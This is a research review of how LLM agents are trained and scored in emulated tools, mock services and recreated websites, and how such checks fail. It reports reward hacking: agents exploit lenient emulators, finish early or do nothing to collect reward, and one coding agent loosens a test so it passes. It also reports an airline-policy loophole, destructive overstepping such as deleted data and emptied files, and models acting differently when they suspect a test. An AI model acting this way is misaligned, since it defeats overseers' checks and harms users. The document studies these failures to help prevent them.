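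Tang and colleagues argue that the emulator need not be accurate. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle, it matters less whether the reported temperature is right than whether the agent chose the right tool, gave the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. This argument holds for facts the agent only passes on, but not for whether the service would have accepted the call, because that is part of what the agent has to learn.

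When Qwen3-8B both simulated the tools and trained as the agent, its score on multi-turn tasks in a standard tool-calling test rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. On τ²-bench it gained about 2 to 3 points in each business, which could easily be chance, since the 95% intervals are 14 to 24 points wide. A version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant gained far more. Its score on simple calls rose from 8% to 84%, probably in part because it learned the required format.

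A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the quality of 100 simulated conversations. The emulated tools scored 3.77 out of 5, the lowest of any component, compared with 4.64 for the simulated user. The model that emulates the tools also serves as the judge, and it was lenient. On 410 attempts with mostly known answers, it approved 93% of the correct ones, but 28% of those it approved were wrong according to the answer key. The key contained some errors, so the true figure may be lower. A mistake the model makes as the tool can also mislead it as the judge, as with a simulated user that grades its own conversation.

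Using a much larger model instead of Qwen3-8B to simulate the environment lowered the agent's score in seven of nine comparisons. This suggests that a more capable emulator doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. It doesn't prove that a smaller emulator is better, because the larger model ran in a compressed form, which may have weakened it.

### From emulated practice to the real environment

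The hybrid run with GTM raises the question of how much real practice an agent still needs after emulated practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, tested this with DreamGym on the benchmarks WebShop (a shopping site), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena (a group of working websites). Their emulator is a model with 8 billion weights, trained on recorded rollouts. For each action, it receives the history, the task and similar recorded steps, reasons about the action's effects, then writes the next state and the reward. It represents a web page as a plain list of elements, which is easier to predict than the page's code.

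The table shows average success for three small agents trained with GRPO. "Real" means the benchmark's own software, not a live site.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Emulated only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Emulated, then real | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Counting PPO results, training in emulation and then briefly in the real environment beat training only in the real environment in 15 of 18 cases, with one-sixteenth of the real steps. Training only in emulation did worse than real training in all six ALFWorld comparisons, so the emulator evidently got something wrong there that a little real training corrected. Emulation helped most on WebArena, where resets are difficult and real training achieved little. The paper reports success rates above 30% there in its text, but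 9.1% to 14.5% in its results table.

Some of the benefit comes from extra tasks rather than the emulator's responses. DreamGym generates new variations of tasks that the agent solves about half the time, which is easy when no database has to contain the right records. Without these variations, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. The zero in the table covers only the agent's own practice and excludes the real rollouts that the emulator learned from.

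### Four ways an emulated tool can fail

Emulators can invent records. In an example from Li, Inan and colleagues, an agent looks up an airline customer whose details are not in the emulator's prompt. The emulator reasons that it should create a plausible record, and supplies an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. A real database would return the actual customer or an error. If any sensible-looking user ID produces a record, an agent can earn reward by guessing IDs instead of asking for them, though the experiments above don't show an agent learning to do this.

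Emulators can also lose track of changes. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues removed the history from DreamGym's prompt, ratings of its consistency fell sharply. With the history, emulators can be very accurate. Li and colleagues' survey of text simulators reports about 99% accuracy per step in ALFWorld. At that rate, about a quarter of 30-step episodes would contain at least one error if errors were independent. An agent could exploit such an error by claiming the same refund twice, though none of these results shows that happening. TRUSTEE would be unlikely to reveal this kind of exploit because its training tasks allow at most three rounds of tool use.

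Li and colleagues point out that a structured record is easier to track and check than free text. A developer could therefore store the order's status as data, have the emulator write only the change each call makes, and include the updated record in the next prompt.

A third failure is to accept malformed calls. When Ren and colleagues gave faulty calls to ten general-purpose models, the models missed the error in 9% to 23% of cases. GTM, which was trained on errors, missed 5%. Agents that train with a lenient emulator may learn a format that real tools reject. This may have happened to the agent released with Simia, which scored 2% when Tang and colleagues tested it on the multi-turn tool-calling tasks, compared with 39.9% for the original model. But Simia prompts both the emulator and the judge to penalise badly formatted calls, and training on a narrow set of tasks in one format could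 also explain the drop. Checking the format in code, as ToolEnv does, avoids the problem and takes little compute.

In the fourth failure, which has no equivalent in ordinary software, the agent's words influence what the tool does. If the agent writes that a manager has approved an exception, the message has no effect on an ordinary refund function, but a language model with the message in its prompt may treat the approval as a fact and issue the refund. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to influence model-played users this way, but the experiments above do not show agents doing so with tools. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the emulator only the tool calls and their results, without the agent's messages or reasoning.

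The closest thing to observed exploitation is GTM's collapse on the unfamiliar retrieval tool, where the agent improved early, then failed as training moved it further from its starting policy. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulated errors. GTM also had the correct answers in its prompt during training, so it could have returned the right passage for a vague query, and the agent may have learned to write queries that fail on a real document collection. The training reward would help separate these explanations. If it kept rising while real accuracy fell, the agent was exploiting the emulator, and if both fell together, the training itself had broken down.

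## How is success checked in copies of websites and services?

A copied website or mock service stores an order's status in a database, whereas a language model simulating a tool may keep it only as text in the conversation. A program can read the database after the task to see what the agent changed. τ-bench scores its shop tasks with such an *end-state check*. The same data always gets the same score, and flattery from the agent cannot change it. But the check covers only what its designer thought of, and agents have earned rewards from faulty checks without doing the task.

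### The check as an algorithm

An end-state check has four steps:

1. Reset the service to known data and save a copy.
2. Run the agent until it stops.
3. Compare the data with the saved copy and list every difference.
4. Test the list for changes that the task requires and for changes that it forbids.

Let Δ be the set of differences, *R* the changes that the task requires, and *A* other changes that are acceptable, such as a new timestamp. A narrow check tests only whether the required changes happened:

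*R* ⊆ Δ

A full check also rejects any change that is neither required nor acceptable:

*R* ⊆ Δ ⊆ *R* ∪ *A*

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order. The agent cancels it correctly, but also replaces the address in the customer's profile with an old one from the order.

| Stored field | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Pending | Cancelled | Required |
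| Refund | $0 | $38 | Required |
| Order last updated | 09:14 | 10:02 | Acceptable |
| Customer's address | 8 Mill Lane | 31 Park Road | Neither |

The narrow check finds both required changes and gives a reward of 1. The full check also detects the changed address, which would send the customer's next parcel to the wrong house, and gives 0. Under the narrow check, attempts that change the address earn the same reward as attempts that don't, so training does not discourage changing it.

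A full check can also mark correct work as a failure. If its author forgets to list the changed timestamp as acceptable, every correct cancellation scores 0, and the agent learns nothing from the task. Some tasks also have several correct outcomes, such as when a customer would accept a refund to a card or as store credit. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers both problems in a checklist for developers. According to the checklist, the reference answer should include every state a successful agent could reach, and the check should cover data unrelated to the task as well as the data the task concerns.

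### WebArena and AppWorld

WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, runs working websites on private servers, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. It has 812 tasks. If a task asks a question, the scoring program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If a task asks for a change, a short program looks up the relevant page or record and tests what it contains. This check is narrow, so a program that looks for a new forum post will not detect that the agent deleted an old one.

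Checking written answers caused problems too. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in the text matching inflated agents' scores on WebArena by 5.2%. According to their checklist, if a test only looks for the right name somewhere in the answer, an agent can pass by listing every plausible name, or even by writing that the answer is *not* that name.

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) made the full check a standard part of every task. It has 750 tasks and simulates nine everyday apps, for things like shopping, payments and music. Its tests compare the apps' databases before and after each attempt. The agent can pass with any sequence of steps that produces the required changes, but it fails if it causes *collateral damage*, meaning changes that the task gave it no reason to make. Such a test would catch the altered address in the cancellation example.

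The drawback is that someone has to decide which records may change in each task. That is feasible for 750 tasks, but training can use tens of thousands.

### Coding agents that build the site and the test

For CUA-Gym, released in May 2026, Wang and colleagues used coding agents to produce 32,112 tasks with scoring programs and to build the 94 mock web applications in which many of the tasks take place. One agent studies the real product through web research and screenshots and writes a specification. A second writes the code. A third tries every control in a browser and reports discrepancies, which the second fixes. A typical application has about 5,700 lines of code and five kinds of record.

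The mocks have no sign-in, real data or connection to outside services. Payments, push notifications and sharing between accounts depend on these, so the mocks replace these features with stand-ins that always respond in the same way. This makes success easier to check, but it leaves out some of the real behaviour, as hand-written mocks generally do.

Each session stores its starting data and its current data, and a single request returns both, along with the differences. The comparison skips fields that change when an agent only looks at something, such as the time of the last view. The sample scoring program in Wang and colleagues' paper adds 0.25 when a chat channel has the right new name, and further points for other required changes. The sample includes no deduction for unwanted changes. The list of differences makes it possible to check for these too, but whoever writes each test still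 has to add that check.

In CUA-Gym, a coding agent also writes the test. If the same agent built the correct final state and wrote the test, the test would tend to check for traces of how the agent had built that state. CUA-Gym therefore uses one agent to set up the starting data and a correct final state, and another to write the test without seeing the first one's scripts. CUA-Gym keeps a task only if the test gives 1 to the correct final state and 0 to the starting state. Several models then vote on the task's quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tries to solve it. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks, and the attempts to solve them removed another 1,278.

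*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, which copies specific live sites. A coding agent using GPT-5.2 works from screenshots of a site to write the pages, the server code, a database and a small Python library for querying the data. The agent then uses the copy in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. Making a copy and its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average. The team made 149 copies, with 7,400 tasks in total.

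A language model writes each VeriEnv task and a program that finds the answer. For example, one task is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program runs the same search through the Python library. This shows that the task is possible, and the search result becomes the answer key.

Four graduate students checked about 30 sampled tasks and found that 90% were possible as described, but only 76% of the scoring programs judged success correctly. The most common cause of wrong judgments was a faulty reset. The copies fill their databases with random data, and some resets did not reuse the same random seed, so the agent searched a different set of apartments from the one in the answer key. Running the answer program again after each reset finds these errors. Chae and colleagues trained agents only on attempts that passed the check, so a program that wrongly accepts an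 attempt adds a bad example to the training data. This is worse than wrongly rejecting an attempt, which only loses that example.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, looked for faults in the websites themselves. They had a language model generate 500 sites with 6,842 tasks and found an average of 12.4 defects per site, of four types:

- structural defects, such as broken links and unreachable pages
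- semantic defects, such as placeholder text or an impossible value in a field
- contradictions, such as different details for the same item on two pages
- missing controls or steps that make a task impossible

Missing controls were among the rarer defects but the most likely to block a task. If a form has no submit button, an agent that fills it in perfectly scores zero, the same as an agent that does everything wrong.

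Their system repairs each site before training starts. Code checks the links, the database and the connections between the two, while language models look for defects in meaning. The system then fixes the most serious defects first, taking into account which other defects depend on them. It stops when no critical defect remains and every task has a workable sequence of steps. The share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 94.8%.

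During training, ordinary code handles scrolling, typing and moving between pages. When the agent changes stored data, for example by placing an order, a constrained writer proposes the change, and the system saves it only if it touches permitted fields and obeys the site's rules. This makes the end state more trustworthy than one that a model-emulated tool generates freely. But the repairs are meant to make tasks possible, so the system may add a button that doesn't exist on any real site.

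*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 tasks, most of them written by people. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The state that defines such a task is spread across local files, open documents, browser tabs and the records of 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking and team chat. Annotators make names, dates and amounts agree across all of them. In some tasks, a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working, so a reset has to restore these scheduled events as well as the stored data.

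Each task has about 27 checkpoints, which the scoring program tests against the final state in any order. Code does most of the scoring. Language models answer yes-or-no questions about things like the look of an edited image, and these questions make up 11.5% of the total score. Human reviewers, coding agents and trial runs were also used to look for ways to score points without doing the task. For example, a check of only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route.

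Checkpoints give more information than a single pass or fail, but partial credit can overstate an agent's success. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks. A developer who trained an agent on the partial score would reward it for a half-finished expense claim, which is of little use to the person claiming the money.

### Rewards for doing nothing

Some of τ-bench's airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, which read the rules and talked to the customer, passed 35%.

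As a training reward, this could push a weak agent towards refusing everything. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of the tasks that need a change and correctly leaves the data alone on 40% of those that don't. Its average reward is 0.62 × 0.30 + 0.38 × 0.40, or about 0.34. Refusing every request would earn 0.38. Training can avoid this outcome if the agent learns to tell the two kinds of task apart, but until then the agent can raise its reward by refusing more often.

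CUA-Gym's rule that the starting data must score 0 closes this loophole, but it also excludes every task where the agent should leave the data unchanged. An agent trained only on the remaining tasks never earns a reward for refusing. One alternative is to pair each impossible task with a possible one. For example, two customers could make the same request when only one has a ticket that allows it. The agent would earn a reward only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses would earn nothing.

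*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports a similar shortcut during training. The agent had to click icons to move through made-up app screens to a target page, then choose the action "complete". The reward depended mainly on the agent's last turn, and early in training the agent began collecting it by choosing "complete" too soon. Its reward rose quickly and its responses became much shorter, but it was not learning to navigate.

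The paper's main formula gives 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise, so an early "complete" would have scored 0. The run with the shortcut therefore seems to have rewarded the form of the last turn, although the paper does not explain how. The team fixed the problem by keeping mostly click actions in training, after which the reward rose gradually and response length stayed steady. This removes the shortcut but gives the agent less practice at deciding when it has finished. Checking which page is open when the agent declares the task complete would also remove the shortcut, without reducing that practice.

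### When the answer key and the rulebook disagree

A check can also reject a solution that its author did not foresee. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which an airline customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The rulebook forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response. But the rulebook also lets every passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. Opus 4.5's solution was to upgrade the customer first and then change the flights, which the benchmark scored as a failure.

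Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but adds that finding a way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the model's system card, which describes the behaviour less favourably, as exploiting a loophole. According to the card, the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a change. So the model could follow the stricter rule once it was stated, and the fault lay at least partly in the policy's original wording.

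The benchmark's answers don't settle which reading is right. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports that the reference solution to airline task 32 upgrades a basic economy booking and then changes the flights. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the revised benchmark, τ³-bench, permits this workaround in task 32 and requires a refusal in task 45, although the same clause governs both. The revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but not the rulebook. It distinguishes the two tasks through the customers' instructions, so an agent trained on both would have to learn from the customer what the airline allows.

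In τ²-bench, Cao found seven airline tasks that depend on an unclear rule. Three models succeeded on 37% of attempts at these tasks and 51% of attempts at the others. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, had the largest drop, about 32 points, compared with about 5 points for the other two. One clause lets an agent offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The models treated a change or cancellation as required before compensation, but the answer key for task 27 did not, and all 12 attempts at that task failed.

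An agent trained on such a task learns one annotator's reading of the rule. Cao recommends clarifying the rulebook before anyone writes the answers, and accepting several outcomes where the rulebook doesn't settle what the agent should do. Clarifying the rulebook seems better for training, because an agent can apply a clear rule to bookings that aren't in any of the tasks.

### What the final data cannot show

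The database does not record most of what an agent told the customer, such as a wrong date for a refund. This may partly explain why people's opinions of the agent were so weakly related to the reward.

The data doesn't record consent either. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that τ²-bench's retail scoring never tests whether the agent verified the customer's identity before acting or obtained a valid confirmation.

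Different sequences of actions can end in the same data, so τ-bench's check can miss an incorrect sequence, although *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits it with capturing whether the agent carried out the correct one. In τ²-bench's shop, an agent must not modify an order again after changing its items. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found three attempts in which the agent changed the items and then the address. All three got full reward because changing the address first, which is allowed, leads to the same final record. The tool for updating addresses evidently accepts a change after the items have been changed, contrary to Cao's conclusion that the shop's tools block every later change to such an order.

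The final data also can't show what risks the agent took. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that recreates the same result. For instance, an agent might delete a customer's file and rebuild it from memory, and score as well as one that corrected a single line. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, describes an agent that got full credit after cancelling two airline reservations without checking whether the customer had already taken any of the flights. The agent had also upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, which the paper counts as a violation. Across the 50 airline tasks, this agent broke the paper's formal version of the rules 29 times.

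Such cases may be common. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

Im's experiments show that a language model reading the transcript can miss what a database check catches. Two people labelled 120 attempts at τ²-bench tasks and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed data when the policy allowed no change. The main judge approved at least 10 of the 11, even with the policy in its prompt. A stronger judge approved six without the policy. With it, the judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct attempts. A one-line rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for any change with whether the agent had made one. The rule uses an answer key to tell whether a change was called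 for, so it works in training, where every task has a key, but not on a company's real conversations, which have none.

Code that also reads the log of tool calls can check some of what the final data leave out. It can test whether the identity check came before the refund, whether the agent looked up the flight before cancelling it, and whether the agent deleted anything. These checks need a complete log. Im also tested safeguards that reviewed each change before it happened, and they rejected valid requests because the summary they used left out the order's status and the customer's identity check. Consent is harder to test. Code can confirm that the customer sent a message between the agent's proposal and the change, but a person or a model has to read the message to tell whether the customer agreed.

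## How can a mock service be compared with the real one?

An end-state check reads the mock service's database, so it can give full reward for a refund that the real service would have rejected. To find such errors, a developer has to compare the mock with the real service. *Record-replay* stores real responses and serves them again, while *differential testing* sends the same requests to both services and compares the responses.

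### Serving recorded responses

Record-replay has three steps:

1. A program sits between a client and the real service and stores each request with its response.
2. During training, the environment looks up each of the agent's requests in this collection.
3. If it finds a match, it returns the stored response.

The recorded responses are real, including odd details that nobody would think to write into a mock. But the method cannot respond to a request that was never recorded. If the collection contains 95% of the requests an agent makes, and misses are independent, an episode with 20 requests has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of matching them all. Training tends to lower that chance, because the agent tries actions that the original client never took.

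When a request matches no recording, some replay tools return an error and others return the response to the most similar recorded request. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from Sock Shop, a demonstration shop for software developers. Its payment service declines charges above $100, but the recordings contain no declined payments, so replay approves a test charge of $100.01. An agent trained this way would never encounter a declined payment.

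*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a stricter recorder for agent runs, which stops the replay with an error as soon as a request differs from the recording. This avoids false responses, but in training the developer would have to discard the attempt, because scoring it 0 would teach the agent to repeat whatever the original client did.

### Sending the same requests to both services

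Differential testing works like this:

1. Put both services in the same starting state, such as one customer with one delivered order.
2. Send the same sequence of requests to each. If a request needs an identifier from an earlier response, such as a new return number, use the one that each service gave.
3. Remove expected differences, such as timestamps and generated identifiers.
4. Compare the status codes, fields and values in the responses.
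5. Look up the affected records in both services and compare those too.

The last step matters because both services may return "success" for a refund even though only one also closed the order. In the third step, removing too little makes every response look wrong, but removing too much hides real errors, such as a wrong arrival date for a refund. That date looks like any other timestamp, but the agent may pass it on to the customer.

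Zhang used differential testing to compare five ways of imitating a service. The 110 test scenarios covered 14 pairs of a service and a program that calls it, taken from three small systems. Code compared the structure of the responses and most of the values. Two language models judged the unclear cases, and a person decided when the models disagreed. The table shows the average share of scenarios that each method got right.

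| Method | Correct structure | Correct structure and values |
|---|---|---|
| Record-replay | 11% | 0% |
| Rules extracted from recorded traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Most similar recorded response, edited to fit the request | 37% | 7% |
| Language model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| Language model with the source code | 99% | 93% |

Replay would do better on routine requests. For two of the three systems, the recorded traffic left out the contents of responses, so there was little to replay. Many scenarios also tested errors and limits that were not in the recordings. But the third system had real responses to successful requests and still got only 7% of scenarios fully right.

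Developers can't reach the 93% for most services that agents use, because companies like Google don't publish the source code. A developer who does have the code can often run the real service instead of a mock. Someone imitating Gmail could expect a result closer to the 18%, and a better model would not raise it much. When Zhang gave 90 failed scenarios to two stronger models, the models fixed only 11 between them. Showing the original model one recorded response per endpoint helped far more, raising the share with the correct structure from 33% to 77% and the share that was fully correct from 18% to 40%.

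### Checking five office services against real accounts

To check ClawsBench's mocks of Gmail and four other office services, Li and colleagues recorded 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts. They compared each mock's responses with the recordings, including nested fields, and wrote 328 automated tests to keep the two aligned. The table shows six of the 11 recurring kinds of bug they found. The last column is a prediction, because they fixed the bugs before testing any agents.

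| Mock | Real service | What an agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A list contains every detail of each item | A list contains only summaries | To skip opening the items |
| A change returns the whole updated record | A change returns only a few fields | To rely on the reply instead of looking up the record |
| An empty field has the value "null" | The field is missing | To write code that crashes when the field is missing |
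| Standard items, such as built-in labels, are missing | They always exist | To create items that already exist |
| A calculated value stays fixed | The service recalculates it | To ignore the value |
| A change has the wrong side effects | The service follows its own rules | To expect the wrong result |

Eight of the 11 kinds concerned which fields a response contains or how it arranges them. Google Docs accounted for 16 of the 65 quirks the team documented, more than any other service, although its real interface has only three methods.

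Li and colleagues left two known differences between the mock and real services in place. A minor one is that the mock calendar includes some fields that the real one omits. The other is that, to keep tasks simple, the mock handles comments and sharing permissions at a Docs address, whereas Google handles them through Drive. An agent trained on the mock could learn to send these requests to an address that doesn't exist in the real service.

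The automated tests check a response's structure, and Zhang's results show how often a response with the correct structure has the wrong values. There are also few recordings. Gmail's mock has 62 endpoints but only 33 recordings, so at least 29 endpoints had no real response to compare with.

### Mocks that run but respond wrongly

Coding agents now write many mocks, and they tend to treat code that runs as finished. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether mocks that run also behave correctly. For each of 165 tasks drawn from Java and Python projects, they took an existing software test, removed the parts that imitate other software, and asked a language model or coding agent to write replacements.

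Coding agents produced working tests more often than models without tools. On Java tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tests passed 44% of the time when it answered in one go, and 71% to 89% of the time when it worked as a coding agent that could run the tests and fix errors. The agents' imitated responses were not reliably more accurate, however. Ning and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 100 by how well they matched those in the original test. On Java, the three coding agents averaged 69 and the six models without tools averaged 62, but on Python the agents averaged 49 and the models 68. Doubling the agents' time limit to ten minutes made more tests pass but did not make the responses more accurate.

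In one task, the test mocked a check for whether a staged rollout rule existed. The original mock returned "true" for only one combination of application, client address and group of settings. The coding agent's version returned "true" for everything, and the test still passed. The equivalent in a mock shop would be an eligibility check that approves every refund.

In another task, the original test required exactly two calls to a function. A coding agent wrote a check for one call, saw it fail, and changed it to "at least once". A coding agent that builds a mock service should therefore not be able to edit the checks that compare it with the real one.

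These results come from small mocks in software tests, not from services that store data. The scoring also required an exact match with the original, so it probably marked some acceptable alternatives as wrong.

### How many matching requests are enough?

Suppose a mock gives a wrong response to a share *p* of requests. The chance of seeing no mismatch in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If we set this to 5% and solve for *p*, we get

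*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *n* requests all match, we can therefore be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 matching requests the limit is 1%, which, as in the earlier example, still allows an error in up to 26% of 30-request episodes. With 3,000 it is 0.1%, or about 3% of such episodes.

The bound holds only if the requests are a random sample of those the agent sends. ClawsBench's passing tests don't provide such a bound, because the team chose the requests and then fixed the mocks until they matched. After a fix, only new requests count. Requests from the same episode are related, so it is safer to sample whole episodes and let *n* be the number of episodes. The bound then applies to the share of episodes that contain a mismatch.

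An overall bound can also hide large uncertainty about rare actions. If only six of the 300 matching requests were refunds, the mismatch rate for refunds could be as high as 39%.

The bound, like any error rate measured before training, stops applying once training changes which requests the agent sends. Suppose the mock wrongly accepts a second refund for the same item, and the untrained agent asks for one in 0.1% of its requests. A sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of containing no such request. If the error earns reward, training might raise the share of these requests to 20%. The mock would then be wrong on 20% of requests, while a developer relying on the first sample would still believe the rate was below 1%. A new sample of 20 requests from the trained agent would have a 99% chance of revealing the error.

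A developer should therefore repeat the comparison at regular intervals throughout training. A program can resend the requests from a random sample of recent episodes to the real service and report the first mismatch in each episode. Requests after the first mismatch are less informative, because the agent chose them after seeing a response that the real service would not have given. The developer then fixes the mock and keeps the request that exposed the mismatch as a permanent test. It also makes sense to check the kinds of request that have become much more common since the last comparison, because an error that the agent is exploiting is likely to involve one of them.

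### When the real service changes

A mock that matches the real service today can be wrong next month, because companies rename fields, add required inputs and change their rules. This is called *interface drift*. Li and colleagues made or refreshed all their recordings between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of testing the agents. A single command repeats the recording and the comparison. If a new recording differs from the old one, the service has changed, but if the recordings agree and the mock differs, the mock was wrong from the start.

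A *contract test* takes fewer resources to run every day. It lists requests that a client depends on and what each response must contain. For example, a refund response must include an amount and a status. Zhang notes that such tests cover only the interactions somebody anticipated. They would catch a renamed field but miss a new limit on refunds unless someone had written a test for it.

Updating the mock does not change what the agent has already learned. If a service starts requiring a reason with every refund, an agent that trained without this input may keep leaving it out. The developer has to test the agent on the updated mock and may have to retrain it.

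### Requests that a developer cannot send

A service's terms of use may forbid automating requests, storing responses or copying the service. Even if they don't, the service may block or slow down a program that sends thousands of test requests. A developer may then be limited to a few hundred requests, which gives a weaker bound.

Recordings from real accounts contain names, messages and payment details. A developer can replace these with invented values, as long as the format stays the same and each customer keeps the same invented identity throughout. Otherwise, a lookup will fail to find the customer's order. The example responses that helped Zhang's model so much had their changeable values removed, so recordings can be useful without private data.

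Some actions, such as emailing a stranger or charging a card, can't be undone, which makes them hard to test on the real service. Test accounts that email only each other solve part of this problem. Some payment companies offer a test mode in which no money moves, but this is also a simulation and may accept a refund that a real bank would delay or reject. For refunds, the best remaining evidence may be the business's records of past ones, which contain only the requests that its staff and customers happened to make.

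## Do actions without consequences make agents careless?

A mock file store can return the same responses as the real one, but mistakes in it have no lasting consequences. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in training, the next reset restores it. If it emails a stranger, nobody receives the message. The agent is therefore penalized for deleting data, spending money or sending messages only if the reward accounts for these actions. The carelessness hypothesis is that agents trained this way take such actions too readily when the consequences affect real people.

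### A question that costs 0.02

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds a large folder that looks abandoned. It can delete the folder immediately or first ask whether anyone needs it. Asking takes an extra turn, which lowers the reward by 0.02. In 2% of cases, the folder holds the only copy of something important. If asked, the user would say to keep it, and the agent would delete something else. Losing that copy does as much harm as ten successful tasks do good, but the scoring program checks only whether enough space is free.

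In training, deleting without asking earns 1.00 and asking first earns 0.98. In reality, deleting without asking is worth 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.80 on average, and asking first is still worth 0.98. By the earlier formula, training multiplies the odds of not asking by exp(0.02/*b*). The table assumes that, before training, the agent asks 90% of the time.

| Penalty *b* | Agent asks | Average reward in training | Average value in reality |
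|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 55% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 14% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At *b* = 0.05, the agent would still ask 86% of the time, so a difference this small matters mainly when the penalty is weak. But when every attempt succeeds, some versions of GRPO can magnify the 0.02, as they can with small differences in user ratings.

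A full end-state check, like AppWorld's tests for collateral damage, would detect the missing folder and score the attempt 0. Deleting immediately would then average 0.98, the same as asking. With a reward between 0 and 1, losing the only copy of a folder scores the same as any other failure, so even a good check can leave the agent with no reason to ask.

In line with this concern, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training did not consistently improve the quality of individual actions, and that it helped more after errors and late in long tasks. An agent that recovers better from mistakes is still dangerous when a mistake can't be undone.

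### How often agents overstep

ClawsBench has 44 office tasks, 24 of which test whether the agent avoids harm. Li and colleagues score these 24 from −1 to 1, with negative scores for irreversible harmful actions and 0 for doing nothing. Agents given instructions for the services and a list of safety rules took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model and the software that ran it. When all six models ran in the same software, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded most often on the ordinary tasks (63%) but tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions (23%). GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate (7%). On a task that called for a one-time inbox clean-up, Opus created more than 23 permanent mail filters.

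Coding agents show the same problem. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) made small, innocent changes to 150 programming tasks and tested for both success and a particular kind of damage. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file's contents to another without duplicating them if it runs again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. Four leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the damage. The team had selected tasks in which weaker agents caused harm, so these figures don't estimate how often such damage happens in everyday work.

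Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that the software around a model can matter more than the model. They gave agents 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a directory that also held the only backup of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of attempts in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The model's training was the same in both, so training alone can't explain the difference. On a smaller set of tasks in Claude Code, stating in the prompt what the user had authorised reduced another model's overstepping from 17.1% of attempts to none.

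### A habit or a belief?

Training could make agents careless in two ways. An agent may learn a habit of acting without checking and carry it into any setting. Or it may be careful when it thinks its actions have real consequences, but mistake a real situation for another simulation.

| Situation | If carelessness is a habit | If it comes from a belief |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees strong evidence that a system is real | It carries on much as before | It becomes more careful |
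| The agent says outright that a system is real | It may still act carelessly | It acts carefully |
| The setting looks artificial | It is as careless as elsewhere | It is more careless than elsewhere |

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of the coding company Cursor said that models sometimes detect that an environment is fake, then try tricks to earn more reward and behave differently than they do in production. This is a developer's testimony, without measurements.

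Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model more careful. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation, and in 39% of the others. Researchers have to measure a model's belief that nothing in the environment is real separately from its belief that someone is judging its conduct.

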